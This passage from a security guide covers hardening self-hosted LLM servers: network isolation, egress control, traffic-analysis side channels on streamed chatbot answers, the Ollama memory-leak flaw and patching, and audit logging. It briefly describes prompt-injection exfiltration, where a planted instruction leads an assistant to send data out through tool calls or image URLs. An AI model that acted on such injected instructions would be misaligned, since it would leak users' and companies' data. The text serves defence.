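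Encryption inside the network protects traffic between the gateway and the model server, which the user's TLS connection to the gateway doesn't cover. Ordinary TLS requires a certificate only from the server, but mutual TLS also requires one from the client, so the model server can refuse a machine that has merely taken over the gateway's address. Mutual TLS doesn't stop an intruder on the gateway, who can use the gateway's certificate. Certificates also expire, and a team may turn off certificate checks to restore service during an outage. OWASP lists unchecked certificates on internal calls as a common mistake.

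A model too large for one machine runs across several, which exchange intermediate results as they produce each token. The software for this exchange is designed for speed and often has neither a login nor encryption. The developers of vLLM, a widely used model server, tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network. That network should carry only this traffic, and the gateway should connect to the model servers through a different one. This separation keeps out the company's other machines but doesn't protect the machines in the group from one another, so a company that shares a cluster with other customers also needs encrypted and authenticated links.

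Administration and debugging interfaces deserve the strictest rules because they can change the system. Remote login, notebooks, cluster dashboards and profiling tools should be off when not needed, and otherwise open only to administrators who use a second factor. A port rule can't fully enforce this because some programs handle administration and ordinary use on the same port. Ollama, for example, accepts both chat requests and commands to create or delete models on port 11434. The gateway should therefore forward only chat requests, which would have stopped the attempts Elzer and colleagues saw to replace models on their decoys.

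### Controlling what leaves

Egress control limits the outside addresses that a system may contact. It matters most for assistants with tools, because an injected instruction may cause the assistant to send data out. Once the model server has its weights, it seldom needs the internet, so its list of allowed addresses can be empty. The software that runs the tools needs a short list of approved addresses. It should have no access to the cloud metadata service, which a virtual machine can contact at an internal address to fetch its temporary credentials.

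An allowlist of IP addresses is hard to write correctly. *Pitfall* (2026), an engineering note, describes a team that allowed only the address range Anthropic publishes for its API. The rule was valid but blocked every call, because clients connect first to Cloudflare, a delivery network in front of the API that uses different addresses. The team withdrew the rule the same day. Allowing Cloudflare's addresses instead would also allow connections to every other site behind Cloudflare, including any that an attacker had set up. A proxy that filters by host name avoids both problems.

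Data can still get out even when the list of approved destinations is correct. An intruder can send stolen text to their own account at an approved supplier, or hide it in the names that a machine looks up in DNS. A manipulated model can also put data into the web address of an image in its answer, as OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* describes. The user's browser then sends out the data when it fetches the image. Rules on the server don't apply to the browser, so the web page has to block images from unknown sites.

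The table maps these measures to SP 800-53 and AISVS. It lists AISVS chapters without requirement numbers because the numbers in OWASP's inventory come from a pre-1.0 draft.

| Measure | SP 800-53 | AISVS chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Private addresses, separate networks | SC-07 boundary protection | 4 infrastructure |
| Default-deny rules inside and outside | AC-04 information flow enforcement; SC-07 | 4 infrastructure |
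| Login and permissions at the gateway | AC-03 access enforcement | 5 access control |
| Rate and token limits | SC-05 denial-of-service protection | 2 input validation; 4 infrastructure |
| Mutual TLS | SC-08 transmission confidentiality and integrity | 4 infrastructure |
| Remote administration | AC-17 remote access | 4 infrastructure; 5 access control |
| Egress control | AC-04; SC-07(10) prevent exfiltration | 4 infrastructure; 10 MCP |

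NIST's low baseline leaves out AC-04 (information flow enforcement) and SC-08 (transmission confidentiality and integrity). An agency that rates an internal chatbot as low impact could therefore meet its baseline without encrypting traffic between the gateway and the model. It should add both controls if staff paste anything confidential into the chatbot.

### Three choices

A VPN (virtual private network) connects a person's device to the company network through an encrypted tunnel. It hides the service from scanners but doesn't control which models each user may call. A gateway checks every request, but if it faces the internet, any flaw in its software is exposed too. The LiteLLM gateways that accepted a published example key show how serious this exposure can be. For an internal assistant, it is better to have staff reach the gateway through the VPN. A public product can't ask customers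 to join the company's VPN, so it has to rely on the gateway, and patching the gateway quickly becomes essential.

API keys and short-lived tokens differ mainly in how long a thief can use them. An API key works until someone revokes it, which is why resellers can trade in stolen ones. A short-lived token comes from the company's login system, identifies a person or program, and expires, perhaps after an hour. The thief then has to steal another token or steal whatever renews it. However, tokens make access depend on the login system, and some older tools accept only keys. Where keys are unavoidable, RAND advises giving each application its own key with the fewest privileges it needs, so that the operator can revoke one without stopping everything else.

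A managed endpoint, where a supplier runs the model, prevents most mistakes with bind addresses and container ports, but the customer still has to guard the key and check the settings. GovTech Singapore recommends a private interface for a managed gateway that serves only internal systems. Trend Micro's *Check for Unrestricted Outbound Network Access* rates unrestricted outbound traffic from an Azure AI service as a high risk, and Azure's terms make the customer responsible for controlling endpoints. For a small team with nobody to maintain firewalls, a managed endpoint with a private connection is probably the safer choice on network grounds. The one network advantage of a self-hosted server is that its traffic need never leave the building.

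### A small deployment, before and after

Suppose a company runs a customer support assistant on one rented machine, with a model server (Ollama), a vector database (Qdrant), a dashboard (Grafana) and a common program for exporting machine statistics. The ports below are the defaults. While debugging a fault, a developer published all of these ports from their containers and opened the cloud firewall. The fix adds a gateway, keeps the other containers on a private network inside the machine, and restricts the cloud firewall. The last column gives the result a tester should get from a phone's mobile connection after the fix.

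| Service and port | Who can connect before | Who can connect after | Test from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 443 | Not yet installed | Anyone, with a login for every request | Answers, but refuses a request without a token |
| Model server, 11434 | Anyone, no login | The gateway | A request for the list of models times out |
| Vector database, 6333 and 6334 | Anyone, no login | The assistant's software | Both ports time out |
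| Dashboard, 3000 | Anyone, shared password | Administrators on the VPN | Times out; the login page appears with the VPN on |
| Metrics, 9100 | Anyone, no login | The monitoring server | Times out |
| Remote login, 22 | Anyone with a valid key | Administrators on the VPN | Times out |

The administrator should confirm that remote login works through the VPN before closing port 22 to the internet, or they may be locked out and need the cloud provider's help to get back in. The database should be among the first services closed, because text can be recovered from the embeddings it stores. OWASP AI Exchange reports that researchers have recovered 50–70% of the words behind stored sentence embeddings and have reconstructed up to 92% of short inputs exactly. If the database's port, 6333, was open for a month, the company should treat the documents themselves as exposed.

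A timeout means something silently dropped the request, as a firewall normally does. "Connection refused" usually means the request reached the machine but no program was listening on that port. That is safe today, but the port opens as soon as a program starts listening on it. The test needs the gateway row as a control, because if port 443 doesn't answer either, the tester's own network may be blocking the scan. A full check covers all 65,535 TCP ports over IPv4 and IPv6, and the team should repeat it after each redeployment, since the old container file may publish the ports again.

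Two more tests have to run from inside the network. An ordinary office laptop should fail to reach the database, and the model server should fail to open a connection to an unlisted website. Teams often leave these checks until last, but without them no one has confirmed that the rules block forbidden connections. In a case study of its own AI platform, Cisco marked the protection from layered controls as "partial", with the tests of its default-deny rules still pending.

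### What encryption does not hide

TLS hides the content of a message but not its length or timing. The encrypted version is longer than the original by a roughly constant amount. This leaks information about chatbots' answers because chatbots stream them, sending each token or small group of tokens as the model produces it. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or a person on the same Wi-Fi, can see a sequence of sizes and pauses that reflects the text. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents.

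Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted packets reveal the topic of a question. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then put each one 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the recorded traffic and tested them on 20 phrasings not used in training. Their score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic) with recall (the share of on-topic conversations that the attacker catches), and guessing gets about 50%. Twelve models scored above 98%, and the most resistant, Amazon's Nova Lite, scored 71.2%. Packet sizes revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100% and timing alone gave 64.3%.

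The most alarming result is McDonald and Bar Or's projection for a case where only one conversation in about 10,000 concerns the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning that the attacker would catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. The test was too small to establish that. For three OpenAI models, projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50%, the drop that a single false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated conversations would cause. A perfect score therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a sample of that size. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 50,000, the test would almost certainly miss it, yet half of the attacker's flags would be wrong at 20% recall. The experiment also covered only one narrow topic and single questions. It shows clearly that topics leak, but less clearly that anyone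 could pick out rare conversations from a country's traffic. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication of real-world use, though a listener who only records traffic leaves no trace.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text of varying length to each streamed message to hide the token's length. Microsoft's Azure copied this fix, and Mistral uses a similar one. Cloudflare had already adopted padding in 2024 in response to work by Weiss and colleagues.

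Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes the risk remaining on Azure after padding as no longer practical. That judgement is plausible for mass surveillance. Padding lowered the attack's score against GPT-4o mini on Azure only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but in the main experiment the same model had a similar score, 93.4%, and the projected precision at 10% recall was just 2.3%, or more than 40 false alarms for every hit. The judgement is weaker for an observer who already suspects one person, because that person's conversations may be on the topic far more often than the one in 10,000 assumed in the projection.

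The other defences are also partial. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested, but the figure for GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's own service fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why. Adding fake packets lowered the figure for the same model to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Later research suggests that hiding traffic size alone is not enough. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open-weight models. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. From the responses alone, they identified which of six types of request the user had made 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, and identified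 the task in about 85% of cases using all traffic measures and in 54–59% with every measure of size removed. Padding would therefore help a good deal, but the remaining traffic patterns would still often reveal what the agents were working on.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware, captured traffic close to the client, and let the classifier choose from a known list. They did not test the commercial providers' fixes. When they trained the classifier on one arrangement of agents and tested it on another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that such an attack needs a listening point on the path and separately trained models for each provider, and gives only a probable answer.

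The attack by Pouryousef and colleagues is still relevant to operators of self-hosted models, because the set-up they attacked resembles an ordinary open-source server without padding. Speculative decoding, a common speed-up, creates a further leak. A fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the model keeps the correct ones, so the number sent at each step depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that included vLLM and used this pattern to tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was over 75% for all four methods tested at a low randomness setting, and between 24% and 99.6% at a higher one.

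If sensitive conversations cross a network that the company doesn't control, the gateway can collect each answer and send it whole. This hides the token-by-token pattern but not the total length and time, and users wait longer for the first word. For other traffic, grouping tokens and adding padding is a reasonable compromise. Microsoft also suggests a VPN, which hides the chatbot's address from the local network and, when many people share one tunnel, makes it harder to separate a single conversation from the rest. On a link that stays inside one locked server room, firewall rules are a better use of effort.

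## Hardening and patching the serving software

Firewall rules and a gateway control who can send requests to the model server, but they don't fix mistakes in how the server handles the requests it accepts. The operator also has to keep the serving software up to date and limit what a flaw in it can expose.

### What the Ollama flaw exposed

In February 2026 researchers at Cyera, a data security company, told Ollama's developers about a flaw that let anyone who could reach a server read its memory without logging in. The flaw later received the number CVE-2026-7482. Scanners and patch-management tools use CVE numbers, which come from a public catalogue, to recognise known flaws.

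The mistake was in the code that builds a new model from an uploaded file. Ollama did not check the data size stated in the file. If the stated size was larger than the actual size, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied neighbouring memory into the new model. The attacker could then have Ollama send that model to an outside address. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the memory could hold system prompts, other users' conversations, and environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts and often include API keys. Version 0.17.1 compares the stated size with the actual size before reading.

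According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the most exposed users are companies that share one Ollama server among all staff and teams that route coding agents through Ollama, since those agents send file contents and tool results to the model. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers are reachable from the internet but gave no method, and the one-day counts by Censys and by Xu and colleagues are far lower. Cyera also said that Ollama listens on all network addresses by default. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* contradicts this, and the official container recipe probably explains the difference.

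### Sixty-eight days without a warning

GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a vulnerability database's copy of Cyera's full account, records that Ollama's developers acknowledged the report on 25 February, shared a fix the same day and asked Cyera to apply for the CVE number itself. Cyera warned the next day that users would not know the update was urgent unless the developers labelled it as a security fix. Cyera applied to MITRE for a number on 2 March, had none by 26 April, and turned to Echo, another organisation that can issue them, which assigned one in two days. The public record appeared on 4 May, 68 days after the fix.

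The release notes for Ollama 0.17.1, reproduced in Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, cover support for a new model family, better memory use and web search, but don't mention security. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* adds that scanners could not raise an alert without a CVE number. The code change was public, though, under the title "ensure tensor size is valid" (a tensor is a block of the model's numbers), and anyone who followed Ollama's code could have worked out the flaw from it.

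The official advice was confusing too. On 22 April CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), a note on what looks like the same mistake under another number, CVE-2026-5757. A different researcher had found it with the help of AI. CERT/CC had notified Ollama on 9 February but could not reach the developers, and it told readers that no patch was available. Version 0.17.1, released eight weeks before the note, already had a check very like the one CERT/CC recommended. Neither record confirms that the fix covers both numbers, so an operator should install a later release and also follow CERT/CC's advice to restrict model uploads.

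A company that installs only updates marked as security fixes would have stayed vulnerable until May, while one that upgraded every month regardless of the release notes would have closed the hole by late March. This is a good argument for routine upgrades, but companies also need to check that the updates are installed. Ollama's developers warned that copies of 0.17.1 would not update themselves to 0.17.4, so users who had received the fix could miss later ones.

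Automatic updates can also be a security risk. The Hacker News reported that Ollama's Windows program did not check an update's signature before installing it, although the macOS version did. An attacker who could interfere with the update could install their own program. The flaw had no patch when the researchers published it, and the advice was to turn off automatic updates. In May 2026, Windows users therefore had to disable the updater and install the memory fix by hand.

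Installing the fix doesn't recover what has already leaked. Cyera advised replacing the keys and tokens of any server that had been open to the internet. Indusface gave the same advice, and noted that a working demonstration of the attack was public and that an attack produced no error in the logs. Requests to create or push a model may still appear in the logs, so they are worth searching for.

### The same mistakes in other serving software

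In August 2025, Wiz published a chain of three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's model server. An error message disclosed the name of a private memory area that Triton's components use to exchange data. Triton then accepted that name in requests from outside, which let an attacker read and write to that memory. Wiz showed that an attacker could use this to run programs on the server without logging in. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

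A vLLM flaw from the spring of 2025, CVE-2025-32444, received the maximum severity score of 10. It affected only installations that used Mooncake, an add-on for moving cached data between machines. The add-on accepted messages from the network without a login and unpacked them with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickled data can contain instructions that run when a program unpacks it, so anyone who could send a message could run code. vLLM 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

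Langflow, a tool for assembling AI applications from ready-made blocks, had a function that checked users' code. In versions before 1.3.0, the function could run some of that code and did not require a login (CVE-2025-3248). Censys counts 18 CVEs in Langflow from 2024 to 2026, 14 with severity scores above 8.0. Four are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The list also includes CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that lets attackers access its database without logging in and get the keys for every model supplier behind the gateway.

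Developers of these programs repeatedly left powerful functions open to people who had not logged in, trusted messages because they seemed to come from inside the system, and accepted an uploaded file's description of itself without checking it. The network controls cover some of these cases. A gateway that forwards only chat requests would block the Langflow function and Ollama's upload function, and an isolated network would keep outsiders' messages from reaching vLLM's add-on. The Triton flaws were in the ordinary request interface, so a gateway might have forwarded the attack, and updating was the dependable fix.

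### How slowly servers change

Censys could read the software version on 89% of the n8n servers it found on the internet. According to Hinton, 76% of those, about 77,000 servers, ran a release affected by at least one flaw with a severity score of 9.0 or more. Censys counted only flaws disclosed between December 2025 and May 2026, and excluding flaws that need particular settings barely changes the share (75.9%). The median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind. Operators can't be expected to install almost one release a day, but four months is long enough to miss several urgent fixes. A vulnerable version doesn't prove that an attack would work, because a proxy may block it, but 67% of the servers exposed n8n's own port with no proxy in front.

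TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* describes Ni8mare, a flaw in n8n that lets a stranger take over a server without logging in. Nearly 60,000 servers were still vulnerable after the developers released a fix.

Between 5% and 9% of Jenkins servers upgraded each month, and the rate hardly changed when a flaw became public, according to Help Net Security. If every server were equally likely to upgrade each month, half of them would still be on their old version after seven to thirteen months. The slower half probably take longer than this implies, because many of the monthly upgrades may come from the same careful owners. A year of scans by Xu and colleagues showed that Ollama servers upgrade even more slowly.

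Owners can upgrade faster when the danger is obvious. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of exposed servers running Cleo's file-transfer software upgraded each month. After the disclosure of a critical flaw, the rate rose to 38.4%, and by January 2025, with a ransomware gang claiming attacks, 63% had moved to a newer version. The number of servers running the oldest versions of the four products Censys tracked hardly fell over two and a half years, and Censys suspects these machines are abandoned. An urgent notice won't help if nobody reads it, which is another reason to give every server a named owner.

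### Patch deadlines

A patching deadline based on severity alone can change with the version of the scoring system. The Ollama flaw scores 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 8.8 (high) under version 4.0. A company that required critical flaws to be fixed in a week and high ones in a month would have a week to fix it under version 3.1 and a month under version 4.0.

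The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) bases deadlines on risk instead. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June, applies to civilian federal agencies, and the full deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. Each deadline depends on whether the machine is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success gives total or partial control. CISA publishes its own answers to all but the first question, which depends on the agency's inventory. The table condenses the 16 combinations of answers set out in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026).

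| Known exploited | Automatable | Control gained | Public internet | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with a check for compromise | 3 days, with a check for compromise |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, with a check for compromise | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
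| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next system upgrade |

On 4 May CISA rated the Ollama flaw as automatable, with total impact and no known exploitation. If the flaw is still not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, the deadline for patching is three days for a server on the internet and 60 days for one that is not. The "total" rating is debatable because the flaw lets an attacker read memory but not change anything. A "partial" rating would extend the three-day deadline to 14 days, which seems too long for a server that may be leaking its keys.

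Sixty days is a long time to allow for an internal server that all staff can reach without a login, because it holds prompts from everyone who uses it. A company that uses the table would do better to treat any model server without a login as public.

The three-day tier should be manageable. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that only about 1% of cases at one large agency fell into it, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Before the directive, however, organisations patched poorly. In 2025 they fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the exploited list, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fully fix one was 43 days.

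Meeting every patch deadline would still leave gaps. The deadlines depend on CISA's ratings, which require a CVE number, so the Ollama fix would have had no deadline for its first 68 days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that, of the flaws with evidence of exploitation, attackers were already using 23.43% on or before the day the CVE appeared. For those flaws, the operator's only protection is whatever was already in place.

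### What limits the damage when a patch is late

The CVE Program's record lists three stopgaps for the Ollama flaw: accepting connections only on a trusted interface, requiring a login for the functions that create and push models, and restricting outgoing connections. Restricting outgoing connections doesn't stop Ollama from reading the wrong memory, but it blocks the known way of getting the data out. Operators can put all three in place before anyone finds a flaw like this.

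**Secrets.** Indusface advises against passing sensitive environment variables to the Ollama process. Moving the same keys into a file only partly helps, because a program that reads the file then holds the keys in memory, where this flaw could expose them. It is safer to give the model server only the keys it needs, and a server that answers prompts from local weights may need none. The gateway and the tool software do need credentials, but they can fetch short-lived ones from a secrets manager, a service that stores keys and hands them out to approved programs. Prompts have to be in the model server's memory, so no way of handling keys protects them. A company can limit how many prompts one leak exposes by running separate servers for, say, the legal and sales departments.

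A container does little against the Ollama flaw, because the attacker reads the memory of the server process inside it. Containers help much more with the Langflow, vLLM and Triton flaws, which let an attacker run programs. The server should run as an ordinary user with a read-only file system and access to little besides the model folder. It should not have access to Docker's control socket, which lets a program start new containers with full rights over the host.

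Graphics processors weaken container isolation because the container needs access to the host's driver. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the processor, that let a malicious container image take over the host (CVE-2025-23266). Containers alone are a poor boundary between customers who don't trust each other, and separate virtual machines or hardware are safer. Workloads within one company can share some NVIDIA processors by splitting them into partitions, each with its own memory. Time-slicing, where programs take turns on the whole processor, doesn't separate their memory in this way.

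**Model files.** An operator should refuse models saved with pickle and use a format that stores only data, such as safetensors or GGUF, the format Ollama uses. These formats prevent a file from carrying a program, but a file can still exploit flaws in the software that reads it. The Ollama memory flaw was in the code for reading GGUF files, and Rapid7 lists another that lets a GGUF file smaller than one kilobyte crash the server. Some models also come with separate Python code, and the setting that lets a server run it should stay off unless someone has reviewed the code.

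A cryptographic hash of a file, such as SHA-256, shows whether the file has changed since someone computed the hash. Ollama identifies uploaded files by their SHA-256 hash, but an attacker's own file also has a valid hash. A digital signature shows who approved the file as well, but it protects the server only if the server refuses unsigned files. If the server can't check signatures, the operator can get most of the benefit by disabling uploads and copying approved models from an internal store. A signed model can still behave badly, because the signature shows only that the company chose it.

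A model server relies on dozens of other packages, and attackers publish fake ones. Hinton reports that in January 2026 attackers offered n8n add-ons that imitated genuine integrations, and at least eight of the add-ons collected credentials. A lock file records the exact version and hash of each package, which prevents an unnoticed substitution. It also keeps old flaws in place, so it needs regular updates. Waiting a few days before adopting a new release gives others time to spot a malicious one, but urgent fixes should be installed without that delay.

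**Inventory and configuration.** The service inventory should record the versions of each service's model server, container image, driver and packages, and the hashes of its model files. When an Ollama CVE appears, the team can then find every affected copy in minutes. The inventory should also include container images that aren't in use. Indusface warns that an outdated image left in the deployment system can reintroduce an old flaw each time the system starts another copy.

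With configuration under version control, the bind address, published ports, container rights and software versions are in files with a recorded history, and a second person reviews each change. An automated tool can then propose updates. The page with Ollama's release notes is one such proposal, in Iron Bank, the US military's store of hardened container images. It would move the recipe from Ollama 0.12.11 to 0.24.0, so the recipe still named a vulnerable version when 0.24.0 came out, though the page doesn't show whether anyone was running it. Someone still has to accept the proposal and test the result. Keys must stay out of these files, because a deleted key remains in the history.

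The table maps these controls to SP 800-53 and to OWASP's AISVS 1.0, which covers model changes in chapter 3, infrastructure and configuration in chapter 4, and the supply chain in chapter 6.

| Control | Value when a patch is late | SP 800-53 | AISVS chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Shows which servers need a stopgap | CM-08 component inventory | 4, 6 |
| Patch deadlines | None until someone installs the patch | SI-02 flaw remediation | 4 |
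| Least-privilege containers, GPU isolation | High if the attacker can run code, low for a memory leak | CM-07 least functionality; AC-06 least privilege | 4 |
| Few secrets in the server process | High for both | IA-05 authenticator management | 4 |
| Signed, data-only model files | High if the flaw needs a malicious file and the server refuses unsigned ones | CM-14 signed components; SR-04 provenance | 3, 6 |
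| Checked dependencies | Low for a flaw in genuine software | SR-03 supply chain controls; SR-11 component authenticity | 6 |
| Configuration under version control | Makes an emergency change quick to apply and reverse | CM-02 baseline configuration; CM-03 change control | 3, 4 |

NIST includes neither CM-14 nor SR-04 in any of its three baselines. An agency can therefore meet even the high baseline without checking signatures on its model files, and has to add that requirement itself if it wants the check.

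## Deciding what to log and how long to keep it

A company that installed the Ollama fix in May 2026 still had to search its logs for earlier attacks, which would have caused no errors. A log that held only errors, or only the last 30 days, would have been little help. Operators have to decide before an incident which events to log and how long to keep them, because they can't recover events that were never logged.

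### Events and fields

Every record needs fields for the time, the component that wrote it, the user or program responsible, the session, the outcome and a correlation identifier. The gateway gives each incoming request a correlation identifier, and every later component copies it into its own records, so an investigator can trace everything that one request caused. The table lists the additional fields each kind of event needs.

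| Event | Further fields |
|---|---|
| Login or permission check | Method, source address, permission granted or refused |
| Model call | Model requested, exact model that answered, system-prompt version, input and output tokens, duration |
| Filter decision | Filter version, rule or score, action taken |
| Document retrieval | Identifier and version of each document returned, result of the access check |
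| Tool call | Tool, arguments that determine its effect, credential used, approval |
| Configuration or model change | Old and new values or file hashes, who made the change, who approved it |
| Access to the logs | Who viewed, searched, exported or deleted what |

GovTech Singapore's *Logging and Monitoring* calls for records of logins, permission changes and administrators' actions, each with the user, time, source and activity. Under NHS Digital's *Principle C1 security monitoring*, auditors look for evidence that someone monitors the viewing, copying, changing and deleting of log data.

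The rows specific to AI have counterparts in OWASP's AISVS. *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (Komenda, 2026) moved 12 requirements from six other chapters into the logging chapter on 19 June. They cover the classifier scores behind filter decisions, the exact identifier of a hosted model, retrieval events, and the identity, permissions, parameters and outcomes of an agent's actions. Two more cover emergency shutdowns and agents that modify themselves.

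Tool calls need the most care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation clicked in the chat window, but the firm's policy requires a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues for a named recipient and attachment. The server's log is complete and contains no grant for that email, so the email broke the policy despite the apparent approval. For another email, the agent's log has neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, and the firm has lost the server's records for that hour, so an auditor can't tell whether the email complied.

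Zhao and colleagues also point out that a current internet-standards draft on agent authorisation lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not its arguments. A log that kept only these fields could record that the clerk's assistant sent an email, but not whether it went to the customer or to a stranger.

The clocks on different systems also need to agree. In the same case, the server logs one approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock ran five seconds fast, the approval would seem to come after the email had left. *V16*, the logging chapter of OWASP's general standard for web applications, therefore requires synchronised time sources.

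### One complete record

Here is a record of one model call for the sales clerk's request, in which the model outputs an instruction for the surrounding software to send the email. The values are invented and the two hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:07.482Z",
  "component": "gateway-2",
  "event": "model_call",
  "request_id": "req-7f3a19c2",
  "session_id": "ses-51d0e6",
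  "user_id": "u-20418",
  "source_ip": "10.4.17.22",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "chat",
  "gen_ai.provider.name": "self_hosted",
  "gen_ai.request.model": "sales-assistant",
  "gen_ai.response.model": "sales-assistant-2026-11-18",
  "model_sha256": "9c41...e07b",
  "system_prompt_version": "contracts-14",
  "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens": 3120,
  "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 64,
  "documents": ["contract-8841/v3"],
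  "filter_version": "f-22",
  "input_filter": "pass",
  "output_filter": "pass",
  "tool_requested": "send_email",
  "gen_ai.response.finish_reasons": ["tool_call"],
  "outcome": "success",
  "duration_ms": 1840,
  "prompt_hmac": "b27d...41aa",
  "content_stored": false
}
```

The request identifier links this record to five others: the gateway's permission check, two more model calls, the document retrieval and the tool call, whose record holds the recipient's address. This record includes two model names because a request often uses a general name, such as "sales-assistant", that points to a newer model after each update. Only the second name, or the file hash, identifies the model that produced the answer.

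The last hash is a fingerprint of the prompt. Microsoft recommends logging one because it reveals repeated malicious prompts without storing their text. However, it matches only exact repeats, and anyone who steals a log of plain hashes can guess short prompts and check each guess by hashing it. The sample therefore uses a keyed hash, which a thief can't reproduce without a key stored somewhere else. Microsoft also suggests logging a cleaned-up sample of the prompt's first 80 characters, but this is still prompt content and could include a name and a diagnosis.

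### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The field names that begin with "gen_ai" come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. It records each operation as a span with a start time, an end time and named attributes, and links the spans of one request into a trace. With shared attribute names, a monitoring tool can add up token use across programs from different suppliers.

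OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the operation and the provider to be recorded for every model call. It also requires the conversation identifier and the requested model when they are available, and an error type when the call fails. Token counts and the name of the answering model are only recommended. Prompts, responses and system instructions are opt-in, and the document warns that prompts and responses are likely to contain personal data.

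These names may still change. According to Greptime (2026), a company that sells a telemetry database, version 1.37 renamed the provider attribute and reorganised the chat history, and each release from then to 1.41 changed the generative AI conventions again. Tools built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using the old names until the operator turns on the new ones. Two services in one company can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records stored under the other. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still marked "Development", and had made no official release there as of 21 August.

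Adopting the names still makes sense, since the alternative is usually a private vocabulary that no outside tool can process. The operator should use the same version across all services and record that version with the data.

OpenTelemetry data needs some additions before it can serve as an audit log. The attributes for a model call don't include the user, system-prompt version or filter result, so the sample record adds them. The provider attribute is only a best guess, because many suppliers and self-hosted servers copy OpenAI's interface and can be recorded as OpenAI. Many teams also keep only a sample of their traces, perhaps one in ten, to save money. The sample is fine for measuring speed, but an audit log built from it would miss the other requests.

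### Metadata only, or content as well

The sample record stores no text from the conversation. The main choice in designing an AI log is whether to store that text, and guidance on this conflicts.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends recording the input, the output and the model's reasoning, because threat detection and forensic work need complete, searchable records. HITRUST, whose security certification is common in US health care, has drafted a requirement to log what goes into and comes out of AI systems. In the clerk's case, if a planted instruction made the assistant send contracts to an outsider, metadata would show the email and its recipient but not the instruction. Logged prompts and outputs also help to find abuse that a single request doesn't reveal, such as a user breaking a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions.

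One argument against storing every prompt is the amount of data a single theft can expose. The Ollama flaw leaked only what was in memory, whereas a service that logs a million requests a day would have 183 million prompts on disk after six months. Data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. OWASP's *V16* advises storing only what is necessary and leaving out credentials, payment details and information that identifies people, which is hard to reconcile with storing every prompt.

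Some projects already leave content out of their logs by default. GitLab's *LLM logging* tells developers not to log user inputs or complete prompts without explicit permission. A flag can turn on fuller logging for a particular user, so support staff can investigate that person's problem without logging everyone's content.

The March 2026 draft of AISVS also favoured metadata. Level 1 of its logging chapter, *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, required logging metadata "without logging prompt or response content by default". A level 2 requirement allowed full content only after a security-relevant event, such as a filter trigger, or where explicit consent and a documented legal basis required it. Another requirement listed the minimum fields as the model identifier, token use, provider and operation type, all of which have OpenTelemetry names.

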